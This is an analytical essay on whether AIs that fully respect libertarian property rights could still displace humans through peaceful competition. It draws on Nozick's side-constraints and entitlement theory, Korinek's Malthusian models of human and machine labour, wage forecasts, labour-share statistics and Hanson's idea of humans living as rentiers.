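# Could AIs that respect property rights still displace humans?

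## What a rule against aggression forbids and what it permits

Libertarianism is a family of political philosophies that give people strong rights over their own bodies, labour and property. Under these views, others, including governments, may use force to stop someone from violating another person's rights, but not to make him serve the good of society or his own good. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the best-known modern statement of these views, the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts.

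Nozick wrote mostly about how humans treat one another. If AIs one day do almost every kind of work better and more cheaply than people can, people could lose income, their share of the world's wealth and eventually their numbers because the AIs outbid and undersell them, even if the AIs never kill, steal or cheat. This report calls that displacement. Whether it would wrong anybody depends on what counts as aggression, which here means force, theft, fraud or the threat of them against a person or their property. It also depends on whether people have any rights beyond the right not to suffer aggression.

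### Rights as limits on conduct

In the chapter *Moral Constraints and the State*, Nozick describes rights as side-constraints, which are limits on what an agent may do to others. These limits hold even when breaking them would lead to better results or fewer rights violations overall.

Nozick explains the surprising last clause with an example. A mob enraged by a crime is about to kill people and burn part of a town. An official could calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the official's aim is to minimise rights violations, he should punish the man, since one violation would then replace many. Nozick calls this outlook a "utilitarianism of rights". It resembles utilitarianism, the doctrine that people should bring about the greatest total happiness, but it minimises rights violations instead of maximising happiness. On the side-constraint view, the official must leave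 the innocent man alone, even though terrible killings will follow, because the mob commits those killings.

Let *V*(*a*) be the total number of rights violations, by anyone, that result if an agent does act *a*, and let *v*(*a*) be the number that the agent himself commits in doing it. The utilitarian of rights picks the act with the lowest *V*(*a*). Someone who accepts side-constraints may pursue any goal he likes, but only through acts for which *v*(*a*) = 0. An AI could meet that condition in everything it does, and we could not infer from this how well the people around it are living.

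Nozick defends side-constraints such as this rule on the grounds that people lead separate lives. It can make sense for someone to bear pain at the dentist now to avoid more later, because the same person benefits. But society is not a larger person whose life is made up of its members' lives. If others sacrifice a man for the general good, he is harmed and they benefit. Nozick thinks that if this idea is strong enough to explain why there are side-constraints at all, it also leads to the libertarian constraint against aggression. If he is right, anyone who rejects that constraint must give up side-constraints altogether, explain them in some other way, or show that starting aggression is compatible with taking separate lives seriously.

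The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds a gap in this reasoning. The fact that costs and benefits do not add up across lives may show that nobody has to sacrifice himself for others, but it does not by itself show that whoever imposes the sacrifice wrongs the victim. Nozick treats the two claims as one. Even with the gap closed, the argument is specifically against using a person as a resource. A competitor typically does not use the people he outcompetes, since he would do just as well, or better, if they had never existed.

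### Owning oneself, and what that does not include

Libertarians often describe a person's rights in terms of self-ownership, the claim that each person has the same rights over his own body and labour that an owner has over a thing. *Nozick on Appropriation* (G. A. Cohen, 1985) called this the foundational claim of libertarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, a self-owner may decide how others use his body and labour, and may sell, lend or give away his rights over them. He also cannot lose those rights without his consent, is owed compensation if others use his body or labour without it, and may enforce these rights.

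Scholars disagree about how far Nozick himself relied on self-ownership. The term appears once in his book, in a passage on property, where he remarks that owning a knife lets him leave it where he likes but not in your chest. He says earlier writers had something similar in mind when they spoke of people having property in themselves, meaning that each person could decide what would become of him and reap the benefits of what he did. Whether self-ownership is the foundation of his theory or follows from something else matters less for displacement, because on either reading a worker who owns his labour still needs a buyer for it, and its price depends on what other people will pay.

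This limit comes from the difference between negative and positive rights. A negative right requires others to refrain from something, such as hitting you, while a positive right requires them to supply something, such as food. Under the theory, everyone starts with only negative rights, and positive rights arise later, mostly through contracts. A shopkeeper is therefore free to offer bread for sale and has a claim against anyone who would stop him by force, but he has no claim to customers.

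Nozick imagines an "ultraminimal" state, which keeps a monopoly on force but protects only those who pay for protection. He argues that someone who cares about rights can consistently support this state, even though it leaves the poor open to attack, if forcing people to contribute to another's welfare violates their rights but failing to give them things they badly need does not. He adds that consistency does not make a position acceptable, and his own minimal state ends up protecting some people who cannot pay, as compensation for forbidding them to enforce their rights by risky methods. But if people have no original right even to protection from murderers, they will hardly have a right to an income.

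He says the same about rights to equality of opportunity or to life, when these mean rights to reach a certain condition. Reaching it takes materials and other people's work, and other people may already have rights over those. In his phrase, particular rights to particular things "fill the space of rights", leaving no room for a general right to be in some material condition. Libertarians can still believe that the rich ought to help the poor, but they deny that anyone may force the rich to do so.

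### How a holding becomes just

A ban on aggression needs an account of who owns what, because if I ride off on a bicycle, I commit theft only if the bicycle is yours. Nozick's account is his entitlement theory, under which a holding is just if it came about by just acquisition, just transfer or the correction of past injustice.

Just acquisition covers how an unowned thing first becomes property. Nozick attaches a form of the Lockean proviso, under which taking the thing must not make those who can no longer use it worse off. Just transfer covers sales, gifts and bequests, and excludes fraud. Rectification covers what people owe for past theft, fraud or enslavement. Nozick did not formulate any of these principles in full, but he held that just steps preserve justice much as valid inferences preserve truth, so whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.

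The steps that would make someone an owner must actually have happened. A thief does not own his victims' money just because they could have given it to him. It is also not enough that nobody did anything wrong. Cohen imagined a rolling pin that rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where a neighbour innocently mistakes it for the one he had lost. Cohen thought Nozick would have to call the neighbour the new owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a just transfer requires an act of the right kind, such as an informed and voluntary exchange. An AI would likewise need proper title to its first machine or dollar, and the absence of a victim would not be enough to establish it.

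Nozick's example of a just transfer involves the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is fair, perhaps an equal one. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. A million people attend during the season, each dropping a quarter into a box with his name on it, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The spectators had a right to spend their quarters, and they chose to spend them on watching him play. People who stayed home still have what they had before. Nozick asks on what grounds they, or anyone else, could complain of injustice.

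The example supports the general claim that whether a distribution of wealth is just depends on how it came about, so it cannot be judged only by who has what. If AIs held 99 per cent of the world's wealth, that alone would not be evidence of wrongdoing.

### The rival next door

A rule against aggression forbids destroying a person's property, but it permits taking away his customers by competing with him, even when that does more damage. Suppose a baker owns premises, ovens and stock worth $100,000, and his business would sell for $300,000 because the neighbourhood is in the habit of buying there. If an arsonist burns the shop down, the baker loses $100,000 worth of property, though he may rebuild and get his customers back. If instead a rival opens next door with better bread at half the price and the customers leave for good, the baker loses the $200,000 by which his business was worth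 more than its contents. That is twice what the arsonist destroyed, but the rival has not violated the baker's rights.

The difference is that the baker owned the ovens, while the $200,000 reflected an expectation about how his neighbours would go on spending their own money. A right to keep his customers would be a right over their purchases, which they never gave him. Neither the size of a loss nor the fact that someone else caused it determines whether it was a wrong.

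Nozick writes that being a more attractive partner in exchange is not comparable to making someone worse off directly, for example by stealing from him. If his wife had turned down another suitor because Nozick was cleverer and better looking, he argues, the suitor would have had no grounds to call this unjust, even though Nozick had not earned his brains or his looks. He adds that the proviso does not cover the harm to a seller when someone else makes the same goods from unowned materials and competes with him. He grants that a person with better opportunities can be seen as blocking a person with worse ones, and says he feels the force of this complaint, but concludes that it does not overturn his theory.

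In Nozick's hardest example of how some people's choices can limit another's options, a worker he calls Z must take a job or starve. Nozick argues that Z still takes the job voluntarily if everyone who shaped his options acted voluntarily and within their rights. On this account, desperate circumstances do not by themselves make a bargain coercive. Z cannot show that someone violated his rights merely by showing how bad his choices were, because whether he was forced depends on whether someone had already violated a right.

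The theory also protects the rival. Nozick lists forcibly keeping others from competing in exchanges among the unjust ways to change who holds what, along with stealing, defrauding and enslaving. If the baker's friends barricaded the new shop, they would be the aggressors.

### AIs as owners and traders

The test case is an economy in which AIs own property, either in their own name or through companies they control. They acquired all of it by working, trading or being the first to use something unowned. They keep their contracts and don't deceive or threaten anyone. They also outperform people at nearly everything they try. The test assumes that the law lets them own property, though whether any legal system would is a separate question.

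In Nozick's theory, whoever makes a thing out of resources he has bought or contracted for owns it, which suggests that an AI starts out as its maker's property. If the AI has rights of its own, the maker's ownership is doubtful, since a person is not something others may own. If it has no rights, then on the face of it any holdings attributed to the AI belong to the people who own the AI or its company. The pure case requires AIs that own property themselves, so it matters what Nozick thinks gives a being rights.

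Nozick offers a conjecture about why others must hold back from treating a being in certain ways. He considers the traditional candidates, among them sentience and self-consciousness, reason, free will and moral agency, and finds that none of them alone explains these constraints. Being clever, for example, does not obviously limit how others may treat someone. He then adds the ability to form an overall picture of one's life and to act on it. A being with that ability can give its life meaning, and he suspects that the constraints are connected to this. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) describes the basis for the constraints as a capacity for self-directedness. Nozick admits that he has not shown why meaningful lives should require constraints rather than an effort to maximise the total meaning in the world.

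The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* treats the relevant capacity as distinguishing humans from animals and commodities. Nozick's wording does not confine it to one species, and he asks about beings from other planets, some of them far superior to us. An AI that pursued long-term plans and limited itself by principles it had accepted would meet much of his description. Nozick also seems to treat sentience as necessary, and that is harder to establish. Memory could matter too. He remarks that if people forgot every evening what had happened that day, it might be legitimate to treat them quite differently, and an AI that remembers nothing from one task to the next resembles those people more than it resembles us. His argument from separate lives also describes a person's life as the only one he has, which fits poorly with a program that someone can copy or restore from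 a backup.

Whether AIs have rights affects what people may do to them, but not what they may do to people, because a person's rights bind anyone who deals with that person, including an AI. Forbidding AIs to trade is aggression against them if they have rights. Even if they have none, it may be aggression against their human owners and customers. However, Nozick suggests, very tentatively, that a right to enter a relationship requires a matching right held by the other party. If so, a customer's right to buy from an AI might depend on whether the AI has a right to sell, or on the rights of some person who sells through it.

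### Three outcomes and one argument

People who worry about AI competition often confuse several things that can occur separately. Suppose humans make up ten units of population and at first earn all of the total income of 100.

| | Total income | Human income | Human population | Income per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Smaller human share | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
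| Lower living standards | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Falling numbers | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, the human share of income has dropped from all of it to a fifth, but everybody is twice as rich. In the third row, people are poorer in absolute terms, although the economy has grown tenfold. In the last row, half the people are gone and the rest live just as well as people did at the start, so average income alone would not show the loss. The population can also fall without poverty if comfortable people choose to have few children.

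None of these outcomes is in itself an injustice in Nozick's sense. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* observes that he restricts justice to duties owed to individuals. On this view, humanity's share of world income is a statistic rather than its property, and humanity as a whole has no right to continue existing. Displacement would be unjust only if it wronged particular people, and the argument below is that it need not.

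1. The AIs aggress against no one.
2. Outcompeting someone, by underselling his labour or outbidding him for goods, violates none of his rights.
3. Such competition can push human wages below the subsistence wage, which is the pay that just covers what a worker needs to stay alive and be replaced, and it can put scarce goods such as land out of people's reach.
4. People without enough capital to live on will then die early, or have too few children to replace themselves.
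5. No libertarian rule requires the AIs to prevent this.

Therefore AIs can honour the side-constraints completely while humanity dwindles.

By assumption, the AIs in this case aggress against no one. The claims about wages, deaths and births are economic and demographic, and someone who rejects Nozick's views entirely could accept them. The moral argument depends on two separate claims, that the AIs do no wrong by competing and that they do no wrong by failing to help afterwards. Someone could grant that a rival baker may ruin you by competing and still hold that he may not let you starve, or that he never fully owned the land under both shops.

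The conclusion is also only about what can happen. It would be true even if AIs fed everyone forever, because the food would be a gift that they could stop giving without violating a constraint.

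## How peaceful competition could lower human wages and numbers

Economists have built models in which competition pushes human wages below subsistence and the human population then falls, without any force or fraud. In the same models, people can also end up much richer. The outcome depends mostly on who owns the inputs to production whose supply nobody can increase, such as land.

### Two populations sharing one supply of land

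Textbook economics treats people as agents who consume and work, and machines as objects that people buy and use. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek drops this distinction. In his model, humans and machines both supply labour. Both also use resources, such as food and housing for humans and electricity and chips for machines, that maintain them, improve them or add to their numbers.

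A growth function describes how the size of each population changes. If a population has size L and each unit of it absorbs resources x, its size in the next period is

L′ = G(x) · L

The level of x at which G(x) = 1 is the population's upkeep. A population grows when it absorbs more than its upkeep and shrinks when it absorbs less. The English economist Thomas Malthus described human populations in roughly this way in 1798, and Korinek applies the same rule to machines.

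In the simplest version of the model, humans and machines produce a single good:

Y = Tᵃ (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵃ

Y is total output and T is the scarce factor, which I will call land. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities. In a competitive market, the owners of land receive a fraction a of output as rent, and the rest goes to labour. The brackets add human and machine labour together, so machines can replace people at a fixed rate in every job.

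### An example with numbers

Let a = 1/2, T = 1, Aₕ = 1 and Aₘ = 10, and let each unit of humans or machines need an upkeep of 1. Without machines, output is the square root of Lₕ, and the population grows until output just covers its upkeep, at Lₕ = 1. Each unit of humans then receives 0.5 in wages and 0.5 in rent.

Once machines are added, total labour, E, is Lₕ + 10Lₘ. Each unit of E earns what it adds to output, which is 0.5/√E, so a machine earns 5/√E and a human earns a tenth of that. Building another machine is profitable as long as a machine earns more than its upkeep. Building stops at E = 25, where a machine earns only its upkeep of 1. Output is then 5, land rent is 2.5 and the human wage is 0.1.

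The human wage has fallen by four fifths while output has grown fivefold. Someone with only labour to sell now earns a tenth of what he needs. The size of the human population depends on who receives the rent, because each unit of humans needs another 0.9 on top of its wage. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that AI landlords spend their rent on other goods rather than extra machines.

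| Human share of land | Rent paid to humans | Humans supported by rent and wages | Humans supported if they farm that land alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.50 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| 36% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people own all the land, the machines allow almost three times as many of them to live on it. If they own 36 per cent, their numbers stay the same as before the machines, and if they own nothing, they die out. In every row, production works the same way and nobody steals or breaks a contract.

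AI landlords might instead spend their rent on more machines than could cover their own costs. If AIs own all the land and do this, the machine population grows to 10, the human wage halves again to 0.05 and land rent doubles to 5. This hurts people without land but would help anyone who still owned some.

Landowners also gain from machines only if the machines are productive enough. Korinek's condition is that (1−a)Aₘ divided by a machine's upkeep must exceed Aₕ divided by a human's upkeep. In the example, Aₘ must be above 2. Below that level, a machine would use up more than it added to output, and the human population would be largest with no machines.

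### Korinek's three exceptions

Korinek then returns to the general model, with many goods, and lets machine productivity keep growing. He states that the human wage and human numbers both tend to zero unless one of these conditions holds:

1. AIs hold no property, so people receive all the rent.
2. AIs have no use for the scarce factors that go into what people consume.
3. Human labour is essential for making something that AIs need.

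The first condition doesn't hold in the test case for libertarians, because the AIs there own property. But Korinek points out that this condition can be interpreted in two ways. People might own everything, including the machines, or the machines might be "emancipated but broke", in which case AIs could own themselves and keep wages that just covered their upkeep, while people kept the land. So the threat to people in this model doesn't come from AIs owning themselves.

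The second condition would hold if, for example, AIs lived on asteroids and had no interest in farmland. It looks doubtful on Earth, since a field that grows wheat could instead hold solar panels or a data centre. The third condition depends on what AIs will buy from people, which economists and lawyers disagree about.

Korinek's slides state the result without proof, and the first condition seems stronger than it needs to be. In the one-good example, the human wage is 1/Aₘ once machines earn just their upkeep, so it tends to zero as Aₘ rises. But land rent is Aₘ/4, which grows without limit, so anyone who keeps a fixed share of the land gets richer. If Aₘ rises from 10 to 100, the wage falls to 0.01 and the rent rises to 25, and people then need only about 4 per cent of the land to keep their original numbers.

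In an economy with many goods, the rent might buy less, because growing food takes land and AIs are bidding for the same land. But a person who keeps enough land to live on can always work it himself, however productive his neighbours are, unless he owes a tax or a debt that rises with the price of land. Human numbers can therefore fall towards zero only if people lack such land to begin with or lose it later. Many people already own no land that could feed them.

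### How people could lose the land peacefully

In a second set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) separates the ways AIs might gain resources within a system of property rights from ways outside it, such as brute force. Within the system, AIs could start with some property and accumulate more because they are more productive or more patient. He adds that an economy run by machines for machines is possible, and rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers.

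Patience affects how much a piece of land is worth to its owner. Suppose a plot brings in $1,000 of rent a year forever. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values it at $20,000, while an AI that discounts at 2 per cent values it at $50,000. If the person sells the plot to the AI for $30,000, both are better off by their own standards. But if the seller spends the $30,000 during his lifetime, his grandchildren inherit neither the land nor the money. Enough sales like this could move people from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

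Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, expect people to be tempted to sell their land to AIs, for two reasons. People may be less patient than AIs, and AIs may earn higher returns on the same land and so offer more for it. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people may need to be barred from selling, but a ban would raise its own problems for libertarians.

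In their account, the transition begins well for most people. At first there are few AIs, and the materials they compete for, such as silicon, matter little to humans. Humanity as a whole gains from trading with the AIs, although workers whose skills are no longer useful lose income. The owners of things that AIs need, including programming skill and intellectual property, do especially well. To most observers, this would look like an ordinary rise in productivity.

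Later, AIs become numerous enough to compete for land and energy. Their production methods and the technology for making more AIs keep improving, while human biology hardly changes. The prices of land and energy rise faster than the incomes of people who own little of either. People consume less, and eventually their numbers fall.

The human population could shrink this way without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people now mostly choose how many children to have, so it is enough if many of them decide they cannot afford the space, education and prospects they want for a larger family. Suppose women have 1.5 children on average and a stable population needs 2.1. Each generation is then about 71 per cent as large as the one before. After five generations, fewer than a fifth as many people are born, and after ten, about 3 per cent as many, even if everyone lives to old age.

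The model also fits people least well on fertility. Its fixed growth function implies that people have more children as they get richer, but over the past two centuries many societies grew richer and had smaller families. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that choosing to have fewer children helped rich countries escape the limits Malthus described. The 2.78 in the table is therefore better read as the number of people the land could support than as a forecast. The prediction for people who cannot cover their upkeep is more reliable, because people without enough food and shelter die whatever they choose.

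### Comparative advantage and the horse

A common reply to fears of automation appeals to comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by performing it, even if they are worse at it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) illustrate this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* with Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billing. Betty needs an hour and charges $300, so both gain if Alice hires her.

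The example works because Alice has a limited number of hours. Suppose she could run copies of herself for $2 an hour each. A copy would finish the return for $1, so Alice would pay Betty no more than $1. Betty would still have a comparative advantage in tax returns over the original Alice, and perhaps a job, but she would not earn enough to live on.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) points out that trade does not always lead both sides to specialise. When one country is far larger than the other, it may produce both goods, and its costs then set the price at which the goods are traded. In an economy with abundant AI labour, the AIs are like the large country. People can gain by trading at the prices set by the AIs' costs, but may still end up with very little.

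The theory implies only that people do at least as well by trading as they would without it. Someone with a farm can refuse bad terms and live off his crops, but someone without land has nothing to fall back on. Paying him ten cents an hour would still be consistent with the theory, because it is better than nothing.

Horses show what this can lead to. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do useful work after tractors and trucks arrived, and there was always some price at which it would have been worth hiring one to pull a cart. But for most horses, that price no longer covered feed and stabling. Their numbers fell largely because owners bred fewer replacements for the animals that died, much like the decline through low fertility that Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

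Comparing human workers to the horses that tractors replaced has limits, because horses owned nothing. If a horse had held secure title to its pasture, it could have kept grazing there or lived on rent from a farmer with a tractor. Horses also could not retrain, save or vote, and they did not buy one another's services. The comparison fits a person who has only labour to sell much better than it fits humanity today, since people own nearly everything that can be owned.

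### Who would still pay for human work?

People may still want other people for some jobs, even when AIs could do them better. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, wages can continue to grow even after AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform every task people can, if there are enough nostalgic jobs to keep human labour scarce.

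However, this demand for human services comes mainly from people, who need income before they can spend it. Two barbers living on land owned by AIs could cut each other's hair at any price, but they couldn't pay for food this way, because the money would only move back and forth between them. As a group, people can buy food, land and energy from AIs only with what they earn from AIs or from their own property. Human services could spread the income of human property owners to people who own nothing. If no humans owned property, those services could support them only if AIs wanted the services too.

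Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that AIs might keep buying human labour for a long time. They need this to be true because they expect repeated trade to keep the peace between humans and AIs. People might stay better at some tasks for longer than expected, for instance because robots struggle with delicate physical work. They also speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer people for certain jobs.

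Their main argument still applies when AIs are better at everything. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. Using chips to control repair robots would leave less chip time for finding primes. The AI may therefore hire people, who don't need its chips to work, to maintain its servers, and pay them with something it can supply easily, such as a vaccine formula. If chip time is valuable enough, the pay could be very high.

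Salib and Goldstein concede that this fails if people use up the same resource that limits the AI. People need energy, so an AI short of energy would rather do the repairs itself. The same problem arises with land if AIs want it for solar panels and people need it for food.

AIs can also make more chips. If chips are scarce and profitable, someone will build more factories, and over time the price of chip time should fall towards the cost of producing it. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn high returns for a while, perhaps a long while, and then to become an ordinary form of capital. After that, energy, land or raw materials are more likely to be scarce, and people need those too. The case for continued human employment is therefore strongest while chip production lags behind demand.

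### Forecasts of wages after full automation

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett estimates the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are his personal guesses, not the output of a model, but he explains his reasoning.

Deploying AIs that can replace workers is like adding an enormous number of workers to the economy. In the short run, the number of AIs may grow faster than the railways, factories and other equipment that make labour productive, so each worker would add less to output and wages would fall. But AIs could also raise wages by helping to build equipment and invent better technology. Barnett thinks this may keep wages high for many years.

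He doubts that technological progress can keep wages up forever. Land and energy would still limit production, and technology cannot improve without end. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year, after 30,000 years it would be about 10¹²⁹ times higher, a figure far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs to the same land lowers wages.

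In Malthus's model, wages could not stay below human subsistence, because workers died and the survivors, being scarcer, earned more. AIs remove this floor because they can replace the missing workers. Wages can then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Crops store around 1 per cent of the sunlight they receive as food, whereas a solar panel turns roughly a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity. Barnett says he is forecasting wages, not welfare, since people might live comfortably on investments, government payments or charity.

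Restrepo reaches a more optimistic result about wages because his model leaves out land. In it, a worker who does the same work as AIs eventually earns the value of the computing power it would take to replace him. If replacing an hour of his work takes ten units of computing power, and each unit adds $3 to output, his wage is $30 an hour. People whose work nobody automates earn less than the value of the computing power needed to replace them, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work too. As computing power grows, labour's share of total income tends to zero, but total wages stay at least as high as they were before AGI.

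He defends that last claim by arguing that a representative group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If this would pay them more than their current jobs, the economy was not using their labour efficiently, which a competitive market rules out. Restrepo admits that the argument fails when production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them, but he replies that wages and land rents together would still rise. This holds in the worked example, where, with one unit of humans, wages and rent add up to 2.6 after the machines arrive, compared with 1 before. But only 0.1 of the 2.6 is wages, so people gain as a group only if they own enough of the land.

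Korinek and Suh simulate the transition to full automation. They divide work into small tasks that all contribute to output, and let machines take over the simpler ones first. Early automation can raise wages, because the remaining tasks still need people and become more valuable. Once machines can do enough of the tasks, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With the starting values Korinek and Suh chose, the wage begins at about 1.4 and drops to 0.5, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. The model has no subsistence level, so we can't infer from this collapse whether workers could still live on their pay.

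Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If a scarce factor receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years, even when automation continues at its traditional pace and some tasks always remain for people. If AIs also automate research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages again. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects, so their results do not show which would be larger.

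In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI's effect on workers' incomes depends on how easily it can replace human labour, measured by the elasticity of substitution. The paper finds that more AI lowers labour's share of income when this elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. Korinek's simple model assumes the extreme case, in which machines are perfect substitutes for people.

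Even average pay can be misleading. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a path to full automation on which the number of human jobs shrinks towards zero and the wage tends to zero for workers as a whole, while average pay in the remaining jobs may stay positive or even grow. Statistics about people who still have jobs would therefore miss most of the loss.

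### What the labour share shows so far

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners of assets. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 52.8 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Output per hour had risen 2.2 per cent over the previous year, while hourly pay after inflation had fallen 0.1 per cent.

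A broader Commerce Department measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. This decline is consistent with the early stages of displacement, but the figures do not show that AI caused it, and it came before the recent advances in AI. The paper also estimates that further automation would raise average wages, though it might increase inequality and lower pay in some sectors. People are not yet working less, either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that hours worked in nonfarm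 businesses rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026.

The labour share does not have to keep falling either. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), it settles at about 40 per cent if automation creates no new work for people, and at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully make up for the automated ones.

Labour's share of national income can also fall without the human share falling. When American workers receive less of that income, the rest still goes to people, who own the companies, land and buildings directly or through funds and governments. In Korinek's model, people are in danger if AIs receive the rest instead, or if it goes to a few human owners and everyone else has only a wage.

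## Whether humans could live on invested capital

Low wages would matter much less to people who had enough other income. Humans own almost all the world's land, buildings and companies today, and AIs could make those assets far more productive. People might then become rentiers, who live on income from property instead of work. The economist Robin Hanson has been developing this idea since 1994, and his account is the most detailed.

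### Hanson's retirement plan

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer before they learn to design an intelligent machine from scratch. He called the copies uploads, and later "ems". Anyone who wanted another trained lawyer could pay for a new copy of an upload that already practised law. Hanson expected copying to continue until wages were close to the lowest pay that any capable upload would accept. Human wages would fall too, but the economy's total wealth would grow.

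Much of that wealth could reach humans through loans to uploads. A new copy needs a computer to run on and might borrow the money for it. If uploads compete hard enough with one another, much of their wages goes to their lenders. Humans who own land and shares in those lenders and other companies could gain more from their investments than they lose in wages. Hanson wrote that they could stop working and still keep getting richer.

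He saw that many people might miss out, because most of their wealth is their ability to work, which would lose its value. He suggested letting people swap a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but thought they might not diversify even if they could. People who did well would still have to accept that their descendants would hold a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth, as "a rich but marginalized lineage".

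In his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compared choosing what sort of AIs to live among to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree cares less about whether the locals want his skills than about low prices and safety from theft. Similarly, he argued, people living among far more capable AIs would mostly need them to respect human property. He expected that if the AIs used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, human "retirement income" would buy a comfortable, though not central, place in their world.

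Hanson thinks an economy run by machines could double every month or even faster, compared with about every 15 years now. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he said that an investment portfolio would grow at the same pace, so people could start with little. At one doubling a month, $1,000 becomes about $4.1 million in a year. But people with nothing invested would get no return, and in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson warned that those "without sufficient assets, insurance, or charity could starve".

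Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, summed up the idea as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots" in *What the Future Holds*, on his blog Bet On It. The economist Julian Simon argued that living standards could keep rising as populations grew. In Caplan's version, wages fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but humans also own land, capital and robots, while the robots have only their wages. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), Caplan rejected Hanson's growth forecast and said the world economy would never double in a year. With slower growth, people would need more capital to start with, but they could still retire on it.

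### Who has capital to retire on

Many people own very little, even though humans collectively own nearly everything. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans held no stocks, and a small group held most of the stocks that Americans owned.

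| US households, by wealth | Share of household-owned public stock, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

On average, a household in the top 1 per cent owned about 2,700 times as much stock as one in the bottom half. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for stocks. If everyone lived on capital, incomes would be at least as unequal as wealth is now.

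The kind of property people own also matters. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house adds nothing to the production of robots, chips or energy. Much of its price comes from the building itself or its closeness to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. The land underneath is usually worth little; the median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A house would still shelter its owner but wouldn't provide income for food.

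People in poor countries would start with even less. For decades, these countries have grown faster than rich ones by importing machines and techniques that make their workers more productive. Once machines can replace the workers, that advantage disappears, and Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Natural resources would help only some countries. They bring in about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

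Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more hopeful in *Life after work*. They expect full automation to make the world so rich that even a small amount of capital will probably pay for a comfortable retirement. They have a stake in this view because they run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. They concede that people with almost no capital might starve, but consider this unlikely in rich democracies because governments there already redistribute a lot of income. Their optimism about people without capital therefore depends on taxes rather than investment.

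### Why income would move from workers to owners

In rich countries, capital's share of income has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent. Trammell and Patel explain why this share has not grown much, even though the amount of capital has grown. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As capital accumulates, each machine earns its owner less, while workers become more valuable because there are more machines for them to use.

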